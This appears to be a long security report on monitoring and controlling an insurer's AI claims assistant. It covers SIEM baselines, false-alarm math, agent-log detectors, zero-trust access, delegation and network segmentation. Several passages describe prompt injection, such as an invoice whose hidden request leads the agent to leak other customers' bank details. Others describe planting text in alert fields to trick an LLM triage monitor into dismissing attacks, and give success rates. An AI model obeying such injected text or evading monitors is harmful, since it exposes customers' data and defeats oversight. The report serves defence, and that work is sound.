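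An update to the model or its instructions can suddenly make a baseline obsolete. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that a model's behaviour may shift even if its public name stays the same, so an insurer that rents a model from a supplier may get no warning. The new version might search documents twice where the old one searched once, which would make every session look abnormal. If the SIEM relearns its baseline from the next fortnight of traffic, the new baseline will include any attack already under way as normal behaviour.

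A safer routine starts before release, when the insurer runs the new version on a fixed set of test requests, compares its tool sequences with the old version's, and uses the results as a provisional baseline. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends that the change log include the approval of each new set of instructions and any change in the supplier's model version. The fixed rule and the record count stay on throughout, because neither depends on how the assistant usually behaves.

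A two-step response also helps while the baseline settles. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a score slightly over the limit puts an agent under review, and only a score more than 1.5 times the limit triggers a hard flag. In the same study's simulations, a limit calculated for the wrong sample size produced false alarms about 90% of the time. The insurer could make this mistake by comparing 12-step sessions with an average over millions of steps, since 12 steps will rarely match a long-run average closely.

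### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 24 of the 2.4 million daily steps, or one in 100,000, are malicious. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of malicious steps and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

24 × 0.99 ≈ 24 true alerts

2,399,976 × 0.001 ≈ 2,400 false alerts

24 / (24 + 2,400) ≈ 1% of alerts are real

At ten minutes each, those alerts would take about 400 hours a day, the work of fifty analysts.

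When attacks are rare, most of the alerts from even an accurate detector can be false. People tend to overlook this, an error statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. The standard treatment in security, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), imagines a small network with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alerts would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. The paper concludes that detection systems are limited by how well they suppress false alarms, and that better recognition of attacks makes little difference.

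He had no studies of security staff, so he used research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. It suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. To be right even half the time, the insurer's detector would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a hundredth of the rate above.

Judging whole sessions instead of individual steps reduces the number of false alerts but doesn't make each alert more likely to be real. If the 24 malicious steps all belong to two sessions and the insurer judges sessions as accurately as it judges steps, it gets 200 false alerts a day instead of 2,400, which saves substantial work. But two malicious sessions in 200,000 is the same base rate, so still only about 1% of the alerts are real.

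Adding a second signal helps more. Suppose it fires on 90% of malicious steps and 1% of harmless ones, and the SIEM raises an alert only when both signals fire.

23.76 × 0.9 ≈ 21 true alerts

2,400 × 0.01 = 24 false alerts

21 / (21 + 24) ≈ 47% of alerts are real

One analyst could get through these 45 alerts in a day. But the pair catches about 21 of the 24 malicious steps, whereas the first detector alone would usually catch them all.

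This result assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that a harmless step that matches one is no more likely to match the other. In practice, it usually is more likely. After a storm, for example, handlers open far more claims than usual and the assistant writes to roofers the insurer has never dealt with, so the record count and the check for new domains both fire for the same harmless reason. If the second signal fires on 30% of the first one's false alerts instead of 1%, 720 false alerts remain and only about 3% of the remaining alerts are real.

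Signals can also fail together, for example when two of them rely on the gateway's records and somebody has taken over the gateway. Signals from separate sources, such as the gateway and the mail server, are less likely to fail together, though a storm would still affect both. The scoring formula given earlier doesn't account for this, since it combines matches as if they were independent. Canale treats its output as a ranking and warns against reading it as a probability.

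Another way to deal with the base rate is to wait before responding to signals. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for when to respond, instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all. The wait would have to be short for an agent that can empty a database in minutes.

Analysts' time is scarce, so Canale compares methods by how many attacks each finds before reaching ten false positives a day. He averages the results over ten runs of his simulated company.

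| Method | Attacks found at its own setting | False positives a day | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signatures on single events | 73% | 4,640 | about 0% |
| Behavioural baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Correlation rules tuned to the company | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Tuned rules and baselines, combined by weighted score | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| The same, with risk passed between linked accounts and machines | 71% | 19 | 71% |

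Signatures are useless in the last column, even though they look best in the first. Growth makes the problem worse. With ten times the people and traffic, another combined method found 32% of attacks within the budget, down from 62%.

These numbers are probably optimistic. The simulation has every log available and about 35 attacks a day on 200 people, a far higher rate than any real company would see, and Canale was testing his own design. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which come from a single source, his methods found the activity of a team of hired attackers within the budget only once.

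### What tests on agents' logs have measured

Most of Canale's attacks are on ordinary accounts and machines. Fewer researchers have tried to detect misuse of an agent from its own records, and those who have tried mostly tested their own detectors.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested whether a detector needs to read the contents of tool calls. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's inputs, its outputs or both. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors that used only the tool's name, the length of the response and a fingerprint of the arguments scored about 0.64. With the text of arguments and responses, the best detector scored 0.975. An insurer that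 strips this text from its logs for privacy should expect to lose much of its ability to detect such attacks.

Zavrak also found that having sessions from the same task in both the training and test data can inflate a detector's score, because the detector can learn which tools go with which task. This overlap raised the score without content from 0.64 to 0.90, although the detector had learned nothing useful about attacks.

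Even the best detector would raise far too many false alerts for the insurer. It caught 93% of attacked sessions but wrongly flagged 7% of normal ones, which would mean about 14,000 false alerts a day across 200,000 sessions. On a second dataset with shorter sessions, similar detectors had false-alarm rates of 21% to 31%. Attacks that changed only the inputs were the hardest to catch. In one run, a detector caught 37% of them, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs. An attacker who swaps the recipient of an email changes a single input, so the fixed rule about new domains would be a better defence against that attack than a learned detector.

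Liu and colleagues tested sequence baselines on two simulated agents, the hospital one and one that handled purchase requests. Their detector first checks whether it has seen the order of tool calls before, then uses a language model to check that the circumstances fit, for example that a referral to orthopaedics follows a complaint about a joint. With the strongest of five models, it found about 96% of abnormal hospital runs and 93% of abnormal purchasing runs. Judging by the published scores, it raised around ten false alarms in 300 normal hospital runs, or about 3%. They also staged attacks on a working agent at a technology company, where the detector found 132 of 140 altered sequences. That agent followed the same five stages every time, so it was much more predictable than the claims assistant.

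*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) openly reports poor results from a smaller test. Del Rosario trained a language model on about 80,000 security examples and tested it on 30 agent traces, half of them malicious. It caught 9 of the 15 malicious traces but also flagged 10 of the 15 harmless ones. In one harmless trace, an agent queried a database, made a report and emailed it, and the model labelled this data theft. The claims assistant does much the same work all day. Thirty traces are too few for a reliable rate, but Del Rosario convincingly attributes the errors to the training data, which had few examples of normal work because about 90% of it concerned attacks. The model had scored 74% on a multiple-choice security exam, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform on real records.

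### What SIEM vendors sell for agents

The research firm Context reports in Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI affecting the world of the SOC* that vendors are repositioning their SIEMs around automation and identity records.

Exabeam has extended its behaviour analytics from staff to AI agents. The product puts prompts, tool calls and actions from the business version of Claude on one timeline and looks for rogue agents and drifting behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *Exabeam brings AI-assisted security investigations to data that must stay on-premises*. In Help Net Security's *Securonix enhances Unified Defense SIEM with AI agent detection and lower data costs*, Securonix advertises detection of abnormal agent activity, risky tool calls, unusual prompts, suspicious exchanges between people and agents, and unapproved AI tools. Abstract's SIEM normalises and enriches events before storing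 them, and attaches automatic responses to individual detection rules.

These features, especially the single timeline, fit the problems described above. But none of the three announcements gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for agents, and the figures they do give come from the vendors or from customers the vendors chose to quote. Securonix says customers can cut SIEM data costs by 30–50%. Abstract quotes an unnamed security chief who automated over 60% of the team's work. Exabeam says its AI handled an average case in about ten minutes, compared with the five hours an analyst would need.

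Exabeam's own security team made that measurement, and the multiple depends heavily on the five-hour figure. *AgentSOC*, citing industry surveys, says the manual work in its phishing example takes several minutes. The two figures may cover different amounts of work, so a buyer should ask what the five hours included.

### Language models as triagers

Exabeam and Abstract both use language models for triage, the first decision about whether an alert deserves a person's attention. The base rate makes this appealing. Canale put two of Google's Gemini models behind his detection stage and let them close alerts that they judged harmless. False positives dropped from about 33 a day to 3. But the models also closed every alert for between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had found. As a result, 31–44% of the detected attacks never reached an analyst, a loss that a count of closed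 alerts would not show.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant deployed in a working security team. The assistant and the analysts reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets, and each time the assistant labelled the activity malicious while the analyst judged it benign. Six of these disagreements were judgement calls. In the seventh, the alert's background notes linked to a known piece of malware as an example, and the assistant reported it as though it were on the machine in question. The assistant only drafted verdicts, so the analysts were able to catch the mistake.

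Canale's better design limits in advance which alerts the model can close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do rare and severe signals. The model can close the rest only if it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated runs, the earlier stages found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model dismissed none of the other 25, while false positives fell from about 18 a day to 6. On three new runs, it dismissed four attacks.

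The system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, and a sufficiently complete history of the account to close one. The second requirement guards against closing an alert merely because the records are sparse.

A triage model also reads text that attackers wrote. If a hostile invoice fools the claims assistant and the SIEM copies the resulting tool call into an alert, the same text may reach the triage model and mislead it too. Canale tested this by adding text to fields that an attacker could control. Crude commands to ignore the alert almost never worked. A program that saw each verdict and tried again with more plausible text did much better. Excluding attacks that the model dismissed even without the added text, the program succeeded against the smaller model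 in 22% of cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4 it succeeded in 17%. Canale had told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, but a model can treat a field as data rather than instructions and still believe a plausible lie in it.

The full pipeline was harder to fool in a small test. The attacking program tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time, because each attack had also set off an alert containing no text that the program controlled. Real attackers would usually have a harder time than Canale's program because they can't see the verdict, and the insurer should keep it hidden from them.

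The insurer could also withhold free text from the triage model and show it only structured fields. That removes most of an attacker's opportunity, but also the content that Zavrak found a detector needs. A reasonable compromise is to let outsiders' text raise the risk of an alert but never be the reason for closing one.

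## How does zero trust decide what an AI agent may do?

An alert usually reaches an analyst after the tool call that triggered it has run. Zero trust adds a decision before the call runs, based mostly on the requester's identity and permissions. This works well for people and ordinary programs but less well for an agent, because text written by a stranger can change what the agent requests without changing its identity.

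### The parts of an access decision

In Rose and colleagues' model, a subject is the person or program making a request, and a resource is whatever the request is for, such as a database or an email tool. Two components sit between them. The policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and the policy enforcement point carries out that decision by opening, monitoring and closing the connection.

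The decision point consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. The policy engine compares the request with the organisation's rules, decides whether to allow it, and logs the result. The policy administrator then creates any credential the session needs and sends instructions to the enforcement point over a control plane, which is separate from ordinary traffic.

Rose and colleagues say the policy engine draws on identity records, data access rules, certificates, the patch status of the requesting machine, reports of new attacks, activity logs and SIEM data. For example, if the SIEM gives a session a risk score of 0.72, the engine could block the session from sending email but still let it search policy wordings. Over a longer period, the security team also uses the data to correct rules that turned out too loose or too strict.

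Access lasts for one session, and permission to use one resource doesn't carry over to another. But Rose and colleagues let an organisation rely on an evaluation of trust made "sometime recently", so it can follow their model without checking every call. That is reasonable for a person who opens a few records an hour. An agent can make dozens of calls in a session and read a hostile document between any two of them, so the insurer should check every call.

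The decision point is a valuable target because anyone who can edit its rules can grant themselves access, and anyone who can take it offline can stop the whole company from working. Rose and colleagues recommend auditing every change to its configuration and running enforcement from several locations.

*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) adapts the model to cloud services. A cloud application often consists of many small programs that move between machines, so a network address is poor evidence of which program is using it. The platform described in the paper combines gateways at the entrance, an identity for each application, and sidecar proxies, small programs that run beside each service and handle its traffic. The same rules then apply wherever the service runs. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov,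 the guidance calls for policies at both the network and identity tiers, and for telemetry that can adjust access rights or trigger a stronger sign-in. At the insurer, a network rule would let the gateway's machine connect to the claims database, while an identity rule would specify which program may look up a claim, and for whom.

### One lookup, from request to result

At 10:14:07, the claims assistant's model asks to look up claim 4417. With a check on every call, the lookup goes through four steps.

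1. **Authentication.** The gateway connects to a proxy in front of the claims database. Each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The gateway also passes on a signed token from the insurer's sign-in service, which names handler 208.
2. **Policy check.** The proxy is the enforcement point. It sends both identities, the name of the function and the claim number to the decision point, which applies this rule:

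```
ALLOW claim.lookup
WHEN  the program is claims-gateway
AND   the handler is on shift and works on this type of claim
AND   the session has read fewer than 40 claims this hour
AND   the session's risk score is below 0.7
```

3. **Short-lived credential.** The policy administrator issues a credential, which the event log records as `cred-5519`. It permits one lookup of claim 4417 within the next 60 seconds.
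4. **Execution.** The proxy uses the credential to run the query, returns the row to the gateway and logs the decision.

The email four seconds later starts again at step 1, because the database credential doesn't work on the mail server. A thief who copied `cred-5519` could read at most one claim, and only within the minute, whereas a thief who copied a database password from a configuration file could read every claim until somebody changed the password.

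The credential also stays out of the model's input. The model only names a tool and its arguments, and other programs handle the credential, so no hidden instruction can get the model to reveal it.

### Whose identity does the agent use?

The first step depends on the gateway having a trustworthy certificate. If the gateway needed a stored password to get one, a thief could steal the password instead. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE helper on each machine gets details from the operating system about the program requesting an identity, such as which account runs it or which software image it came from. If the details match an entry registered by an administrator, the program receives a certificate containing its name, which the helper replaces before it expires.

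This establishes which program is running but very little about what it will do. Two copies of the claims assistant with different standing instructions could receive the same identity unless the insurer registers them separately.

Standards for agents are still developing. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, reports that the US standards body NIST launched an initiative on them in February 2026, and that a companion paper proposes adapting existing protocols, including SPIFFE and OAuth. OAuth is the usual way for one application to get limited access to another. With any protocol, the insurer has to choose whose rights the agent uses.

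With a shared service account, the assistant and several other programs log in to the database under the same account. Old databases often support nothing better, and setup takes minutes. But the account must have every right that any of those programs needs, the database log doesn't show which program did what, and the insurer can't cut off one program without cutting off all of them.

Giving the agent its own identity fixes the last two problems, because the insurer can see which agent made a query and revoke only that agent's access. But the agent's rights are still too broad, so a motor-claims handler could use the assistant to read medical notes. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a caller with few rights gets a program with many rights to misuse them. Tallam considers every agent that acts for others a potential confused deputy. A separate identity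 is best suited to work that isn't done for a particular user, such as a nightly check for overdue claims.

The third arrangement is delegation. The agent presents its own identity together with proof that it acts for a named user, and it may do only what both of them may do:

| | Claims assistant | Handler 208 | Assistant acting for handler 208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up motor claims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
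| Look up injury claims | Yes | No | No |
| Email customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve payments | No | Yes | No |

The same overlap can govern the labels on individual values in the data. Tallam extends the rule to longer chains of agents, where each one can pass on fewer rights than it holds but never more, and expired rights are excluded.

Delegation differs from impersonation, in which the agent logs in as the user. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, on research supercomputers, an agent that a scientist starts for one of three projects can read the files of all three. At the insurer, impersonation would let the assistant approve payments, and the log would show the handler as the approver. An OAuth extension called token exchange avoids this by letting the gateway trade the user's token for a narrower one, which can name both the user and the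 program acting for them.

Delegation has the best balance of the three for the claims assistant, but it requires each tool to handle two identities at once, and many older tools can handle only one.

### Valid credentials, unwanted action

Suppose the repair shop's invoice contains the hidden request for other customers' bank details, and the model acts on it. The next tool call passes every identity check because it comes from the real gateway, on a patched machine, on behalf of a real handler who is on shift.

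Li and colleagues call this the hijacked authorized agent, and Sharma describes the same gap as "trusted identity, untrusted action". In 2020, Rose and colleagues had already warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into a task that the attacker had no right to perform. They pointed out that agents that manage security settings may face a weaker sign-in than human administrators, perhaps a single key where a person needs two forms of proof. They left open how such agents should authenticate.

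The objection is right that confirming who is asking doesn't show that anyone wants the action. But zero trust covers more than identity, and its other parts still limit the damage. Under the lookup rule above, the hijacked assistant can't open injury claims for handler 208, and it must stop after 40 motor claims in an hour. Losing forty customers' bank details would still be serious, so the insurer needs rules that depend on the action itself.

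### Four ways to check the action

The simplest approach is to check the arguments of each call. The decision point could allow an email only if the recipient matches the address on file for the claim, and it should read that address from the claims database, never from the model's output. This would stop the invoice attack if the details were being sent to an outside address. It wouldn't stop a fraudster who has their own claim, because their address is on file. It also wouldn't catch a mistaken promise in the body of the email.

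Sharma's design moves the check into the model's text generation. Software converts the policy into a chart of permitted next steps. Before the model chooses each token, the software sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, so the model can't choose it. Sharma's example is an agent that recommends doses in children's cancer care. The design enforces only the form of an action. As Sharma acknowledges, a harmful action in a permitted form would still run, and the audit record would show it as compliant.

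A second approach ties access rights to a task. When the handler asks about claim 4417, the gateway can take the number from the handler's own message, before the model has read anything from outside. For the rest of that request, the assistant may read only that claim and write only to that customer. The fraudster's attack then fails because the assistant has no other customers' details to send. This is probably the most useful rule for the claims assistant, but it doesn't work when the task is open-ended. Answering "Which storm claims are stuck?" requires access to thousands of records, and no rule can specify in advance which of them matter.

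Li and colleagues apply the idea to files, servers, tools, running time, data volume and sharing between agents. A user can write the limits, pick a template, or have a language model derive them from a task description. If the limits leave something out, the system won't detect the gap, so Li and colleagues advise human review where the stakes are high.

Limits can also depend on what has already happened in a session. In Tallam's example, an agent that reads something confidential loses the right to send data externally. Applied literally, this rule would disable the claims assistant, which can hardly write a useful email without reading the claim first. The rule becomes workable if it makes an exception for emails to the customer on file.

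A third approach matters once agents delegate to each other. Suppose a planning agent gives work to the claims assistant, which gives the drafting to a letter-writing agent. If the SIEM then finds that the planning agent has followed a hostile instruction, the other two still hold valid credentials. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose recalculating each agent's rights at every request:

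rights now = rights delegated ∩ rights allowed on this branch of work ∩ rights allowed by policy, given the reported state of the relevant agents

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both", so new information can remove rights but cannot add any. If the planning agent's state worsens, the letter writer might keep the right to read but lose the right to write. If the letter writer takes in a hostile document, a warning also goes up to the claims assistant, which must then recheck the work that depends on that letter while its unrelated work continues.

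Khan and Syed rely on other systems to detect trouble, which is the weak point, since even the best detector in Zavrak's tests would raise thousands of false flags a day at the insurer. The company can perhaps tolerate that if a flag only means that a handler must confirm outgoing emails, but if it blocks writing altogether, much of the claims department stops. The system also refuses a request when a required record about an agent is missing or out of date, so a broken log feed can become an outage.

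The last approach, which Sharma and Tallam both take, is to let the system escalate a decision to a person instead of allowing or denying the action. Tallam's decision point can also pause or defer an action, narrow the agent's rights, change the arguments or undo a completed step.

The time approvals take limits how often the system can ask for them. If each of the insurer's 200,000 daily sessions sent one email and a handler took 20 seconds to approve it, approvals would take about 1,100 hours a day. If only one email in 500 needed approval, they would take a little over two hours. Requests should also be rare because people who approve hundreds of harmless ones tend to stop reading them. The approval screen should show the recipient and text from the pending call, not the model's summary of them.

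### What researchers have built and measured

The 2026 papers differ greatly in how much of their proposed systems the researchers ran. Li and colleagues built a working system called AEGIS, which uses a program in the operating system's kernel to record an agent's file access, network connections and commands. Every second, the program sends a signed summary to a verifier, which compares it with the limits for the task and can slow, suspend or end the job. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, also built a working system, but theirs uses language models to make access decisions. They designed it for a military network shared by allied countries.

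| Work | Threat | What the authors ran | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A valid agent misled by files, tools or other agents | Full system on one machine, four attacks, three trials each | Detected all 12 | About 0.5 s to detect |
| Roy and colleagues | Suspicious sign-ins and badly maintained devices | Full system, 160 synthetic requests | 152 correct decisions | 45 to 134 s per decision |
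| Tallam | Agents that exceed their delegated rights | Core of the policy engine | Rights narrowed correctly in every trial | Under 10 microseconds per decision |
| Sharma | A valid agent that breaks policy | Mathematical model with 324 distinct states | No forbidden action possible in the model | Target under 1 ms, not measured |
| Khan and Syed | An agent compromised elsewhere in the chain | Worked examples only | No measurements | No measurements |

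AEGIS provides the most relevant evidence because it was tested on agents that had valid credentials and had followed hostile text. Detection took half a second because the attacks began midway through a one-second reporting interval. With ten-second intervals, it took five seconds. In either case, the system acts after the first harmful step. By then the attacks had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. An international bank account number has at most 34 characters, so 500 bytes can hold fourteen of them. The totals were small partly because the test attacks sent small messages. Over a one-gigabit connection, an agent could send about 60 MB in half a second. For bank details, the insurer would want a check that blocks the call before it runs, with something like AEGIS as a backup.

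Li and colleagues also replayed the four attacks in a simulation to compare AEGIS with simpler defences. Network data-leak detection, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four. Analysing each agent's behaviour separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but when the researchers removed its list of known injection phrases, it missed the attack that came through a compromised tool. This weakens their case that limits on behaviour can replace lists of known attacks, although the limits accounted for most of the detections.

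AEGIS raised no alerts in 42 harmless actions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the 42 were a random sample of normal activity, a true false-alarm rate as high as 7% would still be consistent with the result. The verifier seems to use little processor time, under 0.1% at the one-second setting, though a test that only read files ran 28% slower. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, and nobody tried to design one with knowledge of the limits.

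Roy and colleagues' results are a good argument for fixed rules. They gave one language model, Llama 3.1, nine roles, such as checking identities or certificates. Some of the roles can veto a request outright. Otherwise, each role in use gives a trust score s and a confidence c, both between 0 and 1, and the system combines them:

T = Σ(c × s) / Σc

The system allows the request if T, the average trust score weighted by confidence, reaches the threshold for that part of the network, for example 0.85. Averaging can hide a warning from one role. Suppose three roles give a trust score of 1 with a confidence of 0.95, and the role that reads the SIEM gives 0.2 with a confidence of 0.5. Then T = 2.95 / 3.35 ≈ 0.88, and the system allows the request. The confidence values also come from the model, and the formula uses them without checking them.

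In the test, the system made eight errors in 160 requests, wrongly allowing three and wrongly refusing five. The text says that it should have allowed 80 requests and refused 80, but the published counts add up to 82 and 78. This doesn't change the overall error rate. Ordinary if-then rules for the same policies made no errors and took less than a millisecond. The rules had an advantage because the researchers built the requests around clear conditions, such as an outdated patch or a failed sign-in. Roy and colleagues fairly reply that rules need a person to write them and can't respond to new kinds of threat, but they didn't test new kinds of threat.

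The system's slowness alone would rule it out for the claims assistant. The whole request about claim 4417 took seven seconds. Each decision takes the system 45 seconds or more, so checking just the lookup and the email would add at least a minute and a half. A language model could still draft rules for a person to review, where a two-minute wait would not matter.

Sharma tested the logic of a design with a program that explored every state of a simplified model up to eight steps deep and found no route to a forbidden action. This kind of test can expose mistakes in how the parts fit together, but not a missing policy rule or a slow processor. The design depends on a kind of hardware check that takes more than 200 milliseconds, so Sharma would run it once a minute and reuse the result.

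The paper does raise a problem that the others largely pass over, which is how long a new rule takes to reach the agents. Sharma imagines 5,000 medical agents that each make 100 recommendations an hour while a policy change waits 14 days for review:

5,000 × 100 × 24 × 14 = 168 million

Sharma calls these unsafe actions, but that overstates the danger, since the figure counts everything the agents did in the fortnight and the new rule would probably have allowed most of it. The delay is still worth measuring. If the insurer discovers a fraud on Monday but doesn't block the repair shop's invoices until Friday, the assistant will process them all week with valid credentials and full approval.

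### One supplier's version

Microsoft's reference architecture, Zero Trust for AI, arranges these parts around three principles the company already applied to people and devices: verify explicitly, give the least privilege, and assume a breach has happened. For the claims assistant, the first principle would mean checking both the gateway and the handler on each call. The second would limit which documents and tools the assistant can access, and the third would mean designing the email rule as if some invoice will eventually mislead the model.

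Microsoft's principles are sound and closely match those of Rose and colleagues, but Microsoft also sells identity, data protection and SIEM products that can fill the roles in its diagram. Rose and colleagues warn that a zero trust system draws on many data sources, often in proprietary formats, and that changing supplier later may be extremely expensive. Before adopting any supplier's version, the insurer should check whether the decision point can export its rules in a format other products can read, and whether it accepts identities from agents the supplier didn't make.

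## How are AI workloads separated from one another?

The access rule for claim lookups protects the database only from requests that go through the proxy. An intruder who has taken over another program at the insurer could try to connect to the database directly or send data straight to the internet. Segmentation blocks connections that no legitimate task needs. How well this works depends on which connections remain, including indirect ones that are easy to overlook.

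### Separating peers on the same layer

If the insurer adds a complaints agent and also hosts the claims assistant for a smaller insurer, horizontal segregation should separate the two companies, the two agents, different runs of the same agent, and the model servers behind them.

In a cloud, the simplest tool is a security group, a set of firewall rules that the provider applies to a virtual machine's network connection. The insurer could let the gateway's machine connect to the claims database on one port and block all other connections. But the rules cover the whole machine, so if both agents run on it, the same rules apply to their traffic.

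Many organisations run AI systems in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. They manage these containers with Kubernetes, software that places containers on machines and restarts them when they fail. The smallest unit in Kubernetes is the pod, one or more containers that share a network address. By default, every pod in a cluster can connect to every other pod. A Kubernetes network policy selects pods by their labels and lists the connections they may make or accept. The insurer could give each company its own namespace, a named division of the cluster, and block traffic between the two namespaces.

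These policies are easy to get wrong. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) examined 287 open-source Kubernetes applications and found 634 network misconfigurations, about two per application. Policy formats can also mislead because the same line can have opposite effects in different formats. Cisco's (2026) case study of an AI system built in its own laboratory includes a policy that uses an empty rule to block all traffic. An empty rule permits nothing in the format of Cilium, the network software Cisco uses, but the same line permits everything in the standard Kubernetes format.

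Even a correct policy filters traffic mostly by address and port. If both companies' gateways are allowed to connect to the same model server, the policy can't distinguish a routine question from an attack on that server.

A service mesh also lets services verify each other's identity. Each service has a sidecar proxy that encrypts its traffic to other services, and both ends of a connection present certificates, an arrangement called mutual TLS. A program that copies the complaints agent's network address can't impersonate the agent without the private key for its certificate. Mutual TLS doesn't help if the complaints agent itself follows malicious instructions in text it reads, because its certificate is still valid.

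Two runs of the claims assistant are harder to separate because they share a program, an identity and a set of rights. The insurer can start each run in a fresh container with an empty working folder and delete the container afterwards. But containers on one machine share the operating system's kernel, so a flaw in it could let a program in one container take over all the others. A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and can start in well under a second. To escape from it, an attacker would normally need a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that divides the machine, and the hypervisor exposes far fewer functions to attack than a kernel.

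The NSA guidance accepts either hardened containers or virtual machines for running models. Containers are probably enough for the claims assistant, which calls a few fixed tools. An agent that writes and runs its own code is a good reason to use microVMs. Neither stops one run from leaving a hostile instruction for the next if every run can write to the same folder or long-term memory.

GPUs, the chips that run most large models, are expensive, so operators often share them among workloads. With time-slicing, programs take turns on one chip, and a program that uses up the memory can crash the others. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature instead divides some chips into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and processing units. Time-slicing can also hide the real load from monitoring. Cisco found that the usual utilisation figure read zero on time-sliced chips, so a team watching that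 figure would miss an intruder using the chips for their own work.

Dividing a chip doesn't separate two companies that use the same copy of a model. The model server processes their requests together in batches, and it may cache intermediate results for text it has already processed. If the companies share that cache, an unusually fast answer can reveal to one that the other recently sent the same text. Giving each company its own cache prevents this but saves less computing time than sharing one.

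The insurer could go further and give the smaller company its own cluster. Cisco's laboratory has two clusters, one for the models that answer users and one for the models that check prompts and answers for attacks. Each cluster has three machines used only to manage it, so this separation is expensive. It also doesn't separate anything the clusters share, such as a sign-in service or an administrator's laptop.

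### Separating the layers

Vertical segregation limits which layer may connect to which. The claims assistant needs few such connections:

| Layer | May open connections to | What an intruder there could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Gateway | Misuse the sessions of handlers who are signed in |
| Gateway | Model server, document index, database proxy, email tool | Make any call that policy allows |
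| Model server | Weight store, at start-up only | Read prompts, falsify answers, copy the loaded weights |
| Document index and claims database | None of the other layers | Read or change stored data |
| Host machine | Update server | Read the memory of the programs it runs |
| Control plane | Every host | Rewrite all these rules |
| Weight store | None of the other layers | Copy or replace the weights |

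The model server doesn't need a connection to the claims database or the email tool, because the gateway makes those calls. A malicious library on the model server would therefore have to go through the gateway, where the access rules apply, to reach either one.

The control plane should have the strictest separation because it can be used to remove the other separations. Cisco manages its servers over a separate network. The NSA also recommends dedicated workstations and multi-factor sign-in for administrators. These measures make administrator accounts harder to steal, but anyone who steals one and gets onto the management network can still change any rule.

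The NSA recommends storing weights in a protected vault or a "highly restricted zone", limiting access to a few privileged users and requiring two people for each action. The insurer can also encrypt the file and keep the key in a hardware security module, a device built to prevent key extraction. But the model server has to hold usable weights in memory to answer queries, so an intruder on that server can bypass the vault. The insurer therefore also needs to limit what the server can send out.

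The insurer's 1.2 million model runs a day, at perhaps 2 kB of output each, produce an average of only about 28 kB a second. A cap of 1 MB a second on the model server's output would leave plenty of room for busy periods, and a thief would need about 39 hours to send 140 GB through it. That would give the security team time to notice the transfer, provided somebody is monitoring the output volume.

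Models also need a boundary where they enter the system. According to Campbell (2026) in *Zero Trust for AI Systems*, researchers disclosed in early 2025 that some models uploaded to Hugging Face ran malicious code when loaded. The NSA advises organisations to inspect imported models in a separate development zone first. Campbell notes that the US zero trust standard doesn't mention model files or the origin of training data, and he proposes separate controls for data, the model supply chain, the pipeline and the running model. His preprint illustrates the design with a scenario and has not been peer reviewed, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that the design works.

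### Default-deny egress

A default-deny rule for egress blocks all outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list. The insurer's rules could be this short:

```
email tool      -> company mail relay
mail relay      -> outside mail servers
host machines   -> internal update server
update server   -> two named software suppliers
anything else   -> refuse and log
```

Only the mail relay and the update server can reach the internet. If a hostile document leads the claims assistant to request a web address, the network blocks the connection and the SIEM receives a record of the attempt.

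In Cisco's design, each namespace for AI programs starts with all traffic blocked in both directions. A chatbot is then allowed to look up network names and send one type of request to a shared gateway, which checks prompts and answers. It can't skip those checks by connecting directly to a model server. The checking software has its own list of ten outside addresses: seven regional control centres, of which it normally uses one, and three for updates. The insurer could remove the six spare addresses, but it would lose the backup they provide.

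Suppliers' IP addresses change, so lists of allowed destinations usually work better with domain names. But a domain name can be too broad. If the list includes a popular file-storage service, an intruder may be able to send data to their own account there. A proxy that reads the full request can limit access to the insurer's account. Name lookups also leave the company, so the insurer's lookup service should refuse names that aren't on the list.

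A list of approved destinations doesn't stop harmful data from going to one of them. For example, the mail relay will deliver other customers' bank details unless the email rule catches them first. Content filters help, but Cisco's caught US social security numbers and missed text that looked like an access key and a password. Cisco also states that prompts never leave its site, but acknowledges that it did not capture outgoing traffic to confirm this independently.

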